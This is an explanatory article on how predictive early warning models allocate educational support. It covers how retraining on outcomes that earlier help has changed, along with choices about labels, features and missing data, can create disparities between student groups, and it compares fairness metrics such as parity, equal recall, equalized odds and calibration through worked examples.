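# Fairness when predictive models allocate educational support: how retraining on the results of earlier help can entrench group disparities

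## How predictions decide which students are offered help

An early warning system scores students by their predicted chance of failing, dropping out or not graduating, so that staff can offer help early. Schools and colleges use the scores to allocate tutoring, advising and other support that they cannot give to everyone. The scores come from a statistical model fitted to the records of earlier students, and the school or the company that runs the software periodically refits the model to newer records. Some students in those newer records received help because an earlier version of the model marked them as at risk, and their results partly reflect that help. If the new model does not account for this, its predictions about who needs help next can be wrong, and they can be less accurate for some groups of students than for others.

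Help is widespread in American schools but falls short of demand. The National Center for Education Statistics, the federal office that surveys schools, reported that 85% of public schools provided some tutoring in 2024–25, while 31% of students finished the year behind grade level. Among schools with academically focused after-school programmes, only 42% could take every student who needed or wanted a place, according to figures from the same survey programme in Education Research Report's *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (2025). Schools without enough places must choose which students to help, and one way is to rank students by predicted risk.

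### From school records to a flag

Predictions usually draw on what practitioners call the ABC indicators: attendance, behaviour and course performance. Schools already keep these records, so a district mainly has to combine them. *Do Early Warning Systems Work?*, from the Center for Education Policy Research at Harvard University, describes a dashboard in Pasco County, Florida, that links each student's attendance, academic and behaviour records, and an early warning system that alerts teachers and social workers. Larger models also use test scores, family income and school characteristics such as size.

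Vendors disagree about whether predictive models should use race, disability or poverty as inputs. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, by Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, reports that the risk model in PowerSchool, a student records system, uses demographic data. The makers of BrightBytes and Infinite Campus hold that such data should be used only to check a model's accuracy for each group. The argument for including demographic data is that two students with identical grades and attendance may face different odds because of discrimination that the other data do not capture. Some studies find that including demographic data clearly improves predictions, while others find no improvement or even a loss. Baker and colleagues oppose the practice, partly because a school can try to reduce a student's absences but cannot change a student's background.

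The model gives each student a score, which in most systems is a probability. Some systems estimate the chance of failure and others the chance of graduating, but both give the same information. A counsellor cannot do much with a score of 0.43, so the score has to be converted into a flag that marks the student as at risk. One method flags every student whose risk is above a threshold, such as 0.40, however many students that is. The other ranks students from highest risk to lowest and flags from the top until the available places run out.

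A fixed threshold and a fixed number of places give different results when a cohort changes. Students count as chronically absent if they miss at least 10% of school days, and the national rate was 15.1% in 2018–19 and 28.5% in 2021–22 (Diliberti, Chu and colleagues, *Chronic Absenteeism Still a Struggle in 2024–2025*, 2025). A school of 1,000 students that matched those rates and flagged every chronically absent student would have flagged 151 in the earlier year and 285 in the later one. If it had instead flagged the students with the most absences to fill 150 tutoring places, it would have flagged 150 in both years. A student who missed 11% of days in 2021–22 would probably have gone without tutoring because so many classmates missed more. In practice, schools and agencies often mix the two approaches. Wisconsin's education department, for example, considered how many students would fall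 into each risk category when it chose the threshold for its statewide dropout model (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, 2023).

### From a checklist to machine learning

Early warning systems grew out of alarm in the United States about how many teenagers were leaving school without a diploma. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 had led schools to collect far more data, and Perdomo and colleagues date the boom in early warning systems to two 2007 studies that used such data, one in Chicago and one in Philadelphia. Almost half of Chicago's high school students were failing to graduate at the time. Elaine Allensworth, who led the Chicago study at the UChicago Consortium, a research group that studies the city's schools, called dropping out "a predictable event".

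Teachers could work out the Chicago indicator by hand. A ninth-grader was on track with enough credits to move up to tenth grade and no more than one semester F in a core course. The UChicago Consortium found that students who ended the year on track were almost four times more likely to graduate than those who ended it off track. In 2007, the district began a large effort to monitor risk through the year so that teachers could step in early. Ninth-grade attendance also predicted dropping out better than eighth-grade test scores did, according to a summary of the study by Attendance Works, a group that promotes data-driven work on attendance. This was encouraging because schools can notice absences within weeks and perhaps do something about them.

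Later developers used machine learning to weigh the evidence, with computers searching the records of past students for combinations of facts associated with failure. According to Baker and colleagues, the newer models predict significantly better than the early checklists, and they now score millions of learners. Universities and providers of online courses also adopted this approach. Developers routinely refit machine-learning models on new records, whereas a fixed rule such as Chicago's stays the same until somebody rewrites it.

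Use of early warning systems has grown, though the surveys measure slightly different things. In a federal survey, 52% of respondents had some version of an early warning system by 2014–15. In 2024–25, 62% of public schools used what Education Research Report lists as a universal screening tool that draws on student-level data to identify students at risk. This description could cover simple checklists as well as fitted models. *School Attendance Suffers as Parent Attitudes Shift* (Blad, 2024) reported that 70% of districts in a survey of 190 superintendents used early warning systems to address absenteeism.

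The figures for colleges are more recent but rougher. Flaherty and Custer's *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (2026) received responses from 130 American institutions, 6% of those invited. Of these 130, 72% had early alert tools, 54% used predictive analytics to spot at-risk students, and 17% made no use of predictive analytics for student success. The gap between 72% and 54% is plausible because an alert need not involve a prediction. For example, according to Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction*, lecturers at Northern Arizona University themselves raise concerns about attendance, participation or grades, and the alerts go to advisers and support offices.

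### One student's way through the cycle

Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, divide the work of a predictive system into measurement, model learning and action. An invented student, Dana, illustrates these steps.

By the middle of ninth grade Dana has missed 12% of school days, has failed one semester of algebra and has no suspensions. Each of these facts is a feature, an item of information that goes into the prediction. The district's model rests on training data, which is a table with one row for each earlier student. The row holds that student's features and, in a last column, the label: the outcome that the district wants to predict, here 1 for a student who did not graduate on time and 0 for one who did. (A label in this sense records what happened. A flag is a forecast.) Fitting or training a model means adjusting it until its scores match the labels in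 the table as closely as possible. Written out, the score for a student with features x is an estimate of

P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the share of students with those features who fail to graduate. Suppose the table holds 200 earlier students with records like Dana's, and 90 of them did not graduate on time. The simplest possible model gives Dana a score of 90/200, or 0.45. Real algorithms handle dozens of features at once and borrow information from students who are only roughly similar, but the number has the same meaning.

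The school's threshold is 0.40, so Dana gets a flag. A counsellor reads the list and offers Dana tutoring twice a week. The offer helps only if Dana accepts it, and Dana might have a job after school or might not want to go. Dana goes, passes algebra at the next attempt and graduates on time.

Some years later, the district retrains the model by fitting it again with newer rows in the table. Dana's row is now among them, showing 12% of days missed, one failed semester course, and a label of 0 because Dana graduated. Unless the table now has a column for tutoring, nothing in that row distinguishes Dana from a student who recovered without support.

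The central difficulty is that the school could observe only one of Dana's two possible outcomes, Y⁰ without the extra help and Y¹ with it, each equal to 1 for failure and 0 for success. The label is Y¹ for students who get help and Y⁰ for those who don't. To know who needs help, a school has to estimate the risk without it, P(Y⁰ = 1 | X = x), but its records do not contain Y⁰ for helped students. Perdomo and colleagues write that high-risk predictions should be "self-negating prophecies", meaning that if the help works, the prediction that triggered it turns out wrong. Staff who look only at the outcome therefore cannot tell whether Dana graduated because of the tutoring or would have graduated anyway, in which case the prediction was a false alarm.

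### Why schools retrain at all

A district could avoid the difficulty by fitting a model once, on students from before the system existed, and never retraining it, but few districts would want to, with good reason.

Cohorts change, most plainly in how often students are absent. A model fitted to data from 2018–19 is based on students of whom about one in seven was chronically absent. By 2021–22, more than one in four was. Diliberti and colleagues estimate about 22% for 2024–25, though their figure rests on district leaders' recollections and is not strictly comparable. District leaders have said that families now keep children at home for milder illnesses than before the pandemic. If so, missing 12% of days may no longer signal the trouble it used to, and a model with the old weights would overstate the risk of a student like Dana. Kizilcec and Lee observe that predictions are generally more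 accurate the more closely the training data resemble the students being scored.

Tests and records change too. When a state replaces its mathematics test, a model that relied on the old scores loses a feature or receives it on a different scale. A district may start recording tardiness or log-ins to an online course and want the model to use them. Each graduating class also adds records to the training data, which helps most with kinds of students who were rare in the old data.

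How soon the effects of help enter the training data depends on the label, the outcome that the model predicts. A college that predicts course failure has its labels at the end of term, so tutoring offered in the autumn can influence the model by spring. Labels for graduation take years. Wisconsin's model for the eighth-graders of 2020–21 used data from students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Such a long delay only postpones the problem, and a district may have been offering help for half a decade before anything odd appears in the scores.

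### Four meanings of "disparity"

People who say an early warning system treats groups unequally may mean any of four things. One group may have higher predicted risk scores on average. The system's errors may differ between groups, so that it overlooks more of the struggling students in one group than in another. The groups may receive different amounts of help. Or their final outcomes, such as failure or graduation rates, may differ. Most commonly used formal fairness metrics concern differences in errors.

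These disparities do not always change together. In a hypothetical school, groups A and B have 100 students each, and 20 students in group A and 40 in group B would fail without help. The school can help 30 students, and for simplicity, all 30 would otherwise have failed. The help prevents failure for 60% of those who receive it in group A but only 20% in group B, perhaps because more students in group B miss school for reasons that tutoring does not address. The table compares the original scores with scores that a developer has adjusted so that both groups have the same average and each gets half the places.

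| | Original scores (A / B) | Adjusted scores (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 20% / 40% | 30% / 30% |
| Places received | 10 / 20 | 15 / 15 |
| Would-be failures without a flag | 50% / 50% | 25% / 62.5% |
| Failures after help | 14 / 36 | 11 / 37 |

With the original scores, group B has twice the predicted risk and gets twice as many support places, and the system misses the same share of students in each group who would fail without help. The gap in failures between the groups still grows from 20 students to 22, because the help works better for group A. Adjusting the scores equalizes predicted risk and places, but it leaves most of group B's struggling students unflagged and widens the final gap to 26. Total failures are lower with the adjusted scores, at 48 instead of 50, so a school that cared only about the total would prefer them.

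People also disagree about what an equal result would be. Kizilcec and Lee distinguish equality of impact, where both groups gain the same amount and the existing gap stays constant, from equity, where the group that started behind gains more and the gap closes. Most studies of educational technology that they cite found that both groups improved but the advantaged group improved more, which widened the gap.

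An early warning system in a large urban school district identified students with severe attendance problems, but attendance improved only among those from high-income families, according to research by Yusuf Canbolat of Harvard University reported in Education Week (2024). Canbolat suggests that low-income students more often miss school because of jobs, caring for siblings, unstable housing or poor access to health care, which are harder for a school to influence. The study did not test this explanation. An audit that checked only which students were flagged could have missed the disparity, because it arose afterwards.

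## Why a first model already ranks student groups differently

A model can treat groups of students differently before any help has changed anyone's results. Even if a district trains it only on records from before the early warning system existed, those records reflect unequal schooling, and choices about labels, features and missing data can add further distortions. If the model overestimates a group's risk, it flags more students who would have succeeded anyway, which uses up places in support programs and may discourage those students. Students who need help can be missed when their group's risk is underestimated.

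### Unequal schooling and real differences in risk

The base rate, the share of a group that has the bad outcome, often differs between groups because their schooling did. For example, a college student may come from a high school that offered no advanced mathematics and lost many of its teachers every year. If earlier students from that school often failed first-year mathematics, the model will raise this student's score too. It may then wrongly flag a student who has caught up independently and is going to pass.

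Different base rates of failure lead to different error rates even when every risk score is correct. Suppose groups A and B have 200 students each, every student has either a 20% or a 60% risk of failing, and the school flags everyone above 40%. In group A, 50 students have the higher risk, and in group B, 100 do. Then 60 students in group A (30%) and 80 in group B (40%) will fail, but the school flags 25% of group A and 50% of group B. It misses half of the students who will fail in group A and a quarter of those in group B. Of the students who will pass, it flags 14% in group A and 33% in group B.

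Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, found a similar pattern in a national survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. They predicted who would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of their expected high school graduation. The dataset has 15,244 students, but the main results cover only those with complete records who had attended a four-year college. Four common types of model, using 27 features such as grades, family background and school characteristics, predicted the outcome correctly for 77% of students on average. The table shows the results for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. A flag means the model predicted no degree.

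| | Asian | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned no degree | 27% | 28% | 37% | 44% |
| Flagged | 11% | 16% | 39% | 40% |
| Graduates who were flagged | 6% | 12% | 21% | 19% |
| Non-graduates who were missed | 73% | 65% | 28% | 33% |

Black students were 16 percentage points more likely than white students to leave without a degree, but the model was 24 points more likely to flag them. It also wrongly flagged Hispanic and Black graduates more often. These false flags would be the main harm if a college used the predictions to turn away applicants. If it used them to offer tutoring, it would reach about two-thirds of the Black students who needed it but only about a third of the white students who did.

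These students left high school around 2004, so the figures are better evidence of how the errors arise than of how large they are today. A college's own model may also do worse. Gándara said in Tech & Learning's *Colleges Are Using AI To Predict Student Success* that colleges typically use smaller datasets of widely varying quality.

Base rates do not explain the whole difference. In *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, Jeong, Wu and colleagues (2022) predicted which students would be in the bottom half in ninth-grade mathematics, without using race as a feature. In the larger of their two datasets, which covered more than 20,000 students at 940 high schools, the random forest was correct for 75% of white and Asian students and 75% of Black, Hispanic and Native American students, but it underestimated the second group more often and overestimated the first more often. Among students who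 finished in the top half, it wrongly placed 37% of Black, Hispanic and Native American students in the bottom half, compared with 21% of white and Asian students. Among those who finished in the bottom half, it wrongly placed 18% of Black, Hispanic and Native American students in the top half, compared with 30% of white and Asian students.

Jeong and colleagues then removed enough low-scoring Black, Hispanic and Native American students from the data to equalize the base rates. The gap in unwanted flags shrank from 16 percentage points to 11, and the gap in missed students from 13 to 10, so most of each gap had a source other than unequal base rates.

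### Labels that merge different events

Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, counted students at a large American public university as dropouts if they did not return a year after first enrolling. This is a standard measure of retention, but it gives the same label to a student who failed most courses, one who ran out of money and one who transferred to a university closer to home.

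Recording transfers as dropouts can make a group look needier than it is. Imagine two groups of 100 students. In each group, 10 students will leave because they are failing. Another 5 students in the first group and 20 in the second will transfer. The recorded dropout rates are 15% and 30%, so a model will give the second group an average risk about twice that of the first, although both groups have the same need for academic help. A student who is earning good grades and planning to transfer may be flagged and offered tutoring they don't want.

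Money problems can have the opposite effect. A student whose grant runs out in the spring may have had good grades all autumn, so the score stays low and no advisor calls. If most students who leave this way are low-income, the model will miss more chances to help low-income students than others. The best model in a study by Yu and colleagues missed 46% of the residential students who dropped out, and most of the students it missed had low predicted risks. They suspect that ordinary college records leave out important circumstances. A label that combines several kinds of departure could also contribute, but the study did not separate students by their reasons for leaving.

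Course grades raise a similar difficulty. In *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) counted a D, an F and a withdrawal in Virginia's community colleges as the same outcome. Including the D is defensible because, although it earns credit, some programmes do not accept it and it often does not transfer. But a student who withdraws because an employer has changed their shifts may need a different class time, which the score cannot show.

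### Features that work less well for some groups

A community college has much more data on a student who has completed three terms than on one who has just enrolled, so a model tends to give new students scores close to the average. This lowers the predicted risk of new students who are already in trouble, so the college may not offer them help. A group with many new students will have more such cases.

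Bird and colleagues found evidence of this in Virginia, where Black students had shorter enrolment histories. They fitted two logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. One predicted course completion, using 287 features and more than five million course enrolments, and the other predicted completion of a degree or certificate. Among students with the same low predicted chance of success, Black students succeeded less often than white students. A college that gave places to the students with the lowest scores would therefore pass over some Black students and help white students who were at lower risk. The bias was more than twice as large among first-time students as among returning ones. In the degree model, it was also nearly four times as large when "at risk" meant the bottom tenth of scores as when it meant the bottom half, so a college with few places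 would be using the least reliable part of the ranking.

This finding is compatible with that of Gándara and colleagues, whose model flagged Black graduates too often, because scores can be too low for a group that also gets more unwanted flags. In the earlier example of 200 students in each group, suppose the true failure rates in group B are 25% and 65%, so the predicted 20% and 60% are both too low. The school still flags 35 of the 110 group B students who will succeed, or 32%, compared with 14% in group A. Bird and colleagues report that their own models also look too pessimistic about Black students when judged only by unwanted flags.

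In *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues studied the first weeks of college, when student records are most limited. Using data on 2,457 students who entered a private Japanese university in 2016 or 2017, they predicted which students would have a first-term grade average below 2.0. Japanese universities rarely record race or family income, so the researchers used other risk factors: being male, enrolling in one particular department, entering through athletic or cultural admission, and coming from a low-ranking high school. Of the 315 students with at least two of these factors, 41.6% had low grades, compared with 15.9% of the rest.

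Yanagiura and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen student who will get low grades than to one who will not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For logistic regression, the AUC was 0.71 in the at-risk group and 0.75 among the other students. For a random forest, it was 0.74 in the at-risk group and 0.67 among the others, but the researchers trusted this model less because its probabilities matched actual results poorly. Some of the AUC difference may come from how they defined the groups. The risk factors were also features in the model, and a factor that most members of a group share is of little use for ranking them against one another.

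More worryingly, at-risk students with low risk scores got low grades more often than the logistic regression predicted. For example, an athlete from a low-ranking high school might have good school grades that overstate how well prepared he is. His risk score would be too low, and the university might not contact him until he had failed. Adding 33 measures of skills such as planning and teamwork raised the AUC slightly for both groups but did not solve this problem.

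A feature with no missing values can also mean different things for different students. A student may get a mathematics question wrong because of weak mathematics or because they misread the question. If a student understands exponents but struggles with the wording, tutoring software may overestimate their risk in mathematics and assign more practice with exponents when they need help with reading. This is similar to flagging a student for support they don't need.

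In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* (2025), Stinar, Lee and colleagues studied this in MATHia, a program that gives students more practice until it estimates that they have mastered a skill. They analysed 8,549 students over two school years and classed about a quarter as emerging readers. The model predicted lower mastery for emerging readers in 36 of the 50 most used skills, with a gap of 26 percentage points in one skill involving exponents. These gaps may be accurate, because emerging readers also gave fewer correct first answers. Across all skills in 2021–22, 69% of emerging readers' first answers showed mastery, against 78% for other students, while the model's average predictions were 71% and 75%. Overall, the model slightly overestimated emerging readers' mastery, which would give them too little practice.

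### Small groups

Suppose a district's training data include 12 Native American students, of whom 5 did not graduate. The group's non-graduation rate is 42%, but it would have been 25% if 2 of the 5 had earned a few more credits and graduated. If the district flags students whose predicted risk is above 40%, those two students could determine whether it flags a later student with a similar record. Chance may raise a small group's predicted risk, so that some students receive unwanted flags, or lower it, so that some miss out on help. Gándara and colleagues fitted their models to 30 random divisions of the data and found that the results varied much more for Black and Hispanic students than for white students.

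Developers often limit how closely a model can fit the records of a few students, so that chance variation affects its scores less. This also pulls a small group's scores towards the pattern among the majority. If the small group's real risk is higher, its scores will tend to be too low.

Adding more students from a group to the training data does not always reduce bias against that group. Bird and colleagues fitted a model to a sample in which Black students were over-represented and found no sign that under-representation was an important cause of the bias. More records of the same kind may not help if those records are less informative about Black students' chances than about white students'.

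Jeong and colleagues kept the number of students in their training data constant and raised the share who were Black, Hispanic or Native American from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. In the high school data, the share of top-half students whom the model wrongly placed in the bottom half rose from about 20% to 50%, and the share of bottom-half students whom it wrongly placed in the top half fell from about 40% to 10%. These changes occurred in both groups of students, while accuracy for each group changed by no more than about 5 percentage points.

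The students added to the training data were more often in the bottom half, so the average risk in that data rose and the model predicted the bottom half for more students of every race. The eleven models were almost equally good at separating stronger from weaker students, and changing the mix of students had much the same effect as moving the threshold. The gaps between the groups were smallest when the training data contained only white and Asian students. That model would be a poor choice for a support programme, because it also missed the most students in the bottom half, including Black, Hispanic and Native American students.

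### Missing data and how developers fill it in

A developer has to handle blank entries somehow, such as by deleting every student who has one or by imputation, which replaces each blank with an estimate. Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues (2021) compared these options in *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*, using the same national survey as Gándara and colleagues. Weekly hours of paid work were missing for 12% of students, first-year college grades for 7%, and the share of Black teachers at the student's school for 20%.

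Deleting every student record with a blank reduced the training data from 4,416 students to 989, keeping 24% of the white students but only 17% of the Black students. It also seems to have removed many of the Black students who struggled. In the test data, set aside to check the model, 46% of Black students had no degree when blanks were filled in, compared with 32% after deletion. The figures for white students were 28% and 27%. Only 19 Black students remained in the test data after deletion, so the 32% is very uncertain, but the drop makes sense if students with difficult lives are less likely to complete surveys. In that case, deletion makes a group look less at risk than it is, and a model trained on the remaining records may miss students who need help.

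The researchers tried three kinds of imputation: the average of all students, the average of the most similar students, and a method that combines several estimates. All three gave similar results. Imputation improved accuracy and made the differences between groups less erratic, but it widened the average gap in predicted success for Black and Hispanic students. The model flagged 32% of Black students in the test data, compared with 21% when incomplete records were deleted, while the share for white students stayed at 17% or 18%. Anahideh and colleagues treat the wider gap as a loss of fairness. But a smaller gap doesn't help a school find students in need if it arises because the struggling students are no longer in the data.

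Imputation can still misjudge individuals in either direction. A student who works 30 hours a week but leaves that question blank may be assigned the average of 12 hours, which lowers their predicted risk, and they may miss out on help. A transfer student whose excellent grades never arrived from their old school may be assigned average grades, which raises their predicted risk and may lead to an unwanted flag. Some developers also add a feature that records whether an entry was blank, as Yu and colleagues did for grades and test scores. If blanks were more common among past dropouts, this feature raises the risk score of a student who differs from others only in having an incomplete file.

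### Race, income and their proxies

When a model uses race or income directly, students with the same grades and attendance can get different risk scores. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) reports that Wisconsin's dropout model uses both. If low-income students with a given record have failed more often than richer students with the same record, the model gives the next low-income student with that record a higher risk score. This can identify a student whose difficulties do not yet show in their grades, but it also puts an unwanted flag on a student who does not have those difficulties.

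Other features can act as proxies, carrying some of the same information. Suppose a model has postcodes but no income data, and students from one postcode have often dropped out. A new student from there gets a higher risk score than a classmate with identical grades who lives elsewhere. If the student's family is comfortable and lives close to the school, flagging the student for help is probably unwanted. But if the earlier students dropped out because of a two-hour bus journey that the new student also has to make, removing the postcode would lower the student's score and could mean they miss out on help.

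Jeong and colleagues tested for proxies in their high school data by training a model to predict students' racial group from the other features. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 66% for guessing "white or Asian" for everyone. The five most predictive features were the student's first language, family income, one parent's marital status, and the other parent's education and occupation. Removing these five narrowed the gap in unwanted flags from 16 percentage points to 11 and hardly changed accuracy. Removing all the family and socioeconomic features narrowed the gap to 9 points but reduced accuracy by about 4 points. Proxies therefore explained part of the gap, even though they predicted race only weakly.

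### The dispute over demographic predictors

Baker and colleagues would use demographic data only to check whether a model is fair. They argue that demographic predictors can reinforce existing bias and that the categories are often crude. Schools also partly control some categories. A school cannot change a student's home language, but it can teach English until the student is no longer classed as an English learner. Baker and colleagues suggest that a continuous measure of fluency would reflect this progress better than a yes-or-no category.

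Their review of the mixed evidence on accuracy includes a 2018 study by Kleinberg and others in which models of college grades performed substantially better when they included race. Later studies found no benefit, and one found that predictions became substantially worse. The results may differ because Kleinberg's models had fewer other features. *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions*, which used public datasets from several countries, supports this explanation. Demographic features did not improve accuracy when the data already included some information about students' performance or activity. The models still gave weight to these features, so a student's background could affect the score without improving the predictions.

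Yu and colleagues found similar results but make the opposite recommendation. They favour including gender, minority status, financial need and whether a student's parents had attended college, partly because leaving these attributes out can amount to a "colorblind" approach that ignores the unequal conditions students face. They compared models with and without the four attributes, using data on 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students, and tested the models on the newest cohort. Accuracy for residential students was 83.9% in both cases, while accuracy for online students was 75.8% with the attributes and 75.6% without them. Differences in errors between groups did not change significantly either.

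Their other reason is that the attributes slightly lowered the risk rankings of groups with higher dropout rates. Among the 6,939 online students in the test, those with high financial need moved down by an average of 60 places, while the others moved up by about 105. Yu and colleagues see this as a small gain in fairness. In a support programme, however, students ranked lower are less likely to get help, and 46% of the high-need students dropped out, compared with 41% of the others. The change is an improvement only if the high-need students' earlier scores were too high for their actual risk, which comparing rankings cannot show.

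Bird and colleagues compared scores with actual results and found that the effect of using race depended on the model. Adding race to the course model, or fitting separate models by race, reduced the bias against Black students with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The same changes did not have this benefit in the degree model, even though both models drew on the same colleges and much the same records. A college would therefore have to test its model with and without race on its own students, and it needs demographic records to do so whether or not it uses them as predictors.

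## Fairness metrics and what each would do to the list of students

An audit of an early warning system compares groups of students on fairness metrics, such as the share of students the model flags or the share of struggling students it misses. The groups can have equal rates on one metric and very unequal rates on another. A school that changes its list to equalize one metric adds some students and removes others.

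An invented college has 1,000 students and 200 tutoring places. Group A has 400 students, 160 of whom would fail without help, and group B has 600, 120 of whom would fail. The base rates are therefore 40% and 20%. The model flags 110 students in A and 90 in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would fail | 80 | 60 |
| Flagged, would pass | 30 | 30 |
| Not flagged, would fail | 80 | 60 |
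| Not flagged, would pass | 210 | 450 |
| Flag rate | 27.5% | 15% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |
| False-flag rate | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Precision | 73% | 67% |

Nobody has had tutoring yet, so the auditor can treat each recorded outcome as the outcome without help. This assumption is no longer safe once tutoring has changed some results. In the formulas below, Y = 1 means a student would fail without help, F = 1 means the model flags the student, and G is the student's group.

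### Equal flag rates

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, means that the model flags the same share of each group:

P(F = 1 | G = A) = P(F = 1 | G = B).

An adviser's list then has the same mix of groups as the college, and students in both groups have the same average chance of an offer. With 200 places, both flag rates must be 20%, so A's places fall from 110 to 80 and B's rise from 90 to 120. If precision stayed the same in each group, the list would include 58 of the 160 students in A who would fail (36%) and 80 of the 120 in B (67%). But precision would probably rise in A, where the college would drop the lowest-ranked flagged students, and fall in B, where it would add students whom the model had ranked too low for a flag. Recall would then fall a little less in A and rise less in B than in this calculation.

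Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that parity can hold while a model serves one group badly. The college could choose 80 students from A with the model and 120 from B by lottery, but the lottery would find only about 24 of the 120 struggling students in B. Parity also rules out a perfect model, which would flag 40% of A and 20% of B if there were a place for everyone who needed one.

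Kizilcec and Lee say parity describes the long-term goal, in which all groups stay enrolled at equal rates, but ignores current differences in dropout. Unequal flag rates are therefore weak evidence of a faulty model. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) audited models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. On a large set of British mathematics data, the models predicted correct answers about 11 percentage points less often for students from low-income families than for other students. Students from low-income families did answer correctly less often, 53% of the time against 60%, so part of the gap in predictions reflected a real difference.

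### Equal recall and equalized odds

Equal recall, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, compares only the students who would fail:

P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

A struggling student then has the same chance of an offer in either group. The college's list meets this condition, with a 50% chance in each group, but its advisers never hear about 80 struggling students in A and 60 in B.

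Two auditors could both report "equal opportunity" but have measured different errors, because the term's meaning depends on which outcome each auditor calls positive. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems that vendors control, treats predicted success as the positive result. Equal opportunity in that study means that successful students are wrongly flagged at the same rate in each group.

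Equalized odds requires equal recall and equal false-flag rates together:

P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for y = 0 and y = 1.

The college's list fails this test, because a student in A who would pass is twice as likely to be flagged as one in B. To meet it with the same recall and the same 200 places, the model would have to split its 60 false flags in proportion to the number of students in each group who would pass, with 20 in A and 40 in B. Each group would then have 100 places. Moving thresholds would not produce this list, because the model would have to be better at predicting which of A's students would pass. Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition gives the organisation making the decisions a reason to collect better data about the group it predicts badly, since a perfect model always satisfies the definition.

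### Equal precision and calibration

Equal precision, or predictive parity, compares only the flagged students:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = B).

Flagged students in both groups are then equally likely to pass without help. At this college, 27% of flagged students in group A and 33% in group B would have passed anyway, so the time advisers spend with flagged students is slightly more often unnecessary in group B.

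Equal precision by itself is a weak guarantee of fairness. Kizilcec and Lee imagine a course that 25% of men and 50% of women will drop. A model could flag every man, for a precision of 25%, and a few women chosen so badly that only 25% of them would drop the course. Precision would be equal, but all the men would get help and almost none of the women who needed it would.

Calibration applies to the scores behind the flags. With S for the score, calibration within groups means that

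P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

for every score s and each group g. Of the students in A with a score of 60%, 60% would fail, and the same is true in B. Some researchers use a looser definition in which the two groups need only have the same failure rate at each score. The Virginia models that Bird and colleagues tested did not meet even this looser definition. If calibration fails in that way, an adviser who reads two equal scores as equal need will be wrong about one of the students.

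Suppose the college's scores are calibrated and take these values:

| Score | Group A: students (would fail) | Group B: students (would fail) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 (56) | 30 (24) |
| 60% | 40 (24) | 60 (36) |
| 28% in A, 12% in B | 290 (80) | 510 (60) |

The college flags everyone with a score of 60% or more, which gives the original list. Precision still differs, at 73% and 67%, because more of A's flagged students are in the 80% row. Calibrated scores can also be nearly useless. A model that gave everyone in A a score of 40% and everyone in B a score of 20% would be perfectly calibrated, but all 200 places would go to randomly chosen students in A.

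### Recall among the top k students

When a college fills k places from the top of its ranking, each group's recall among the top k is

(students who would fail and rank in the top k) / (all students who would fail).

The result depends on k. With 200 places, the college reaches half of the struggling students in each group. If a budget cut leaves 100 places, they all go to students with 80% scores. The college then reaches 56 of 160 struggling students in A (35%) and 24 of 120 in B (20%), although the model has not changed. An audit at one list size can therefore miss a disparity that appears at another.

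Each place that moves from A to B lowers recall in A and raises it in B, so for any k, only one division of the places gives equal recall, apart from ties, as Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) explain in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*. With 100 places, giving 55 to A and 45 to B makes recall 27.5% in both groups. The list then includes 77 students who would fail, down from 80, because 15 students in A with 80% scores lose their places to 15 in B with 60% scores. A student who loses a place this way could fairly complain. Kizilcec and Lee note that separate thresholds conflict with individual fairness, the principle that similar students should get similar treatment.

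In practice, recall at the top of a ranking can differ widely between groups. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Machine learning for public policy*, built models for El Salvador's education ministry to find the 10,000 students at highest risk of dropping out in one part of the country. The ministry could not afford to support every student at risk. Before any correction, recall differed by as much as 250% between students who were much older than their classmates and the rest.

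### Why the metrics cannot all be equal

A single identity connects the base rate, precision, recall and the false-flag rate. Take a group of n students with base rate p. There are pn students who would fail, and the model correctly flags recall × pn of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is

recall × pn × (1 − precision) / precision.

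Dividing by the (1 − p)n students who would pass gives

false-flag rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall.

For group A, this is 0.667 × 0.375 × 0.5 = 12.5%. For group B, it is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

The first factor depends only on the base rate. If a model had the same precision and recall in both groups, the false-flag rate in A would be about 2.7 times the rate in B (0.667 / 0.25). The table compares the original list with three others. The equal-flag row assumes unchanged precision, and the last two rows would need a different model.

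| List (A / B) | Places | Recall | False-flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 110 / 90 | 50% / 50% | 12.5% / 6.25% | 73% / 67% |
| Equal flag rates | 80 / 120 | 36% / 67% | 9% / 8% | 73% / 67% |
| Equalized odds | 100 / 100 | 50% / 50% | 8% / 8% | 80% / 60% |
| Equal recall and precision | 114 / 86 | 50% / 50% | 14% / 5% | 70% / 70% |

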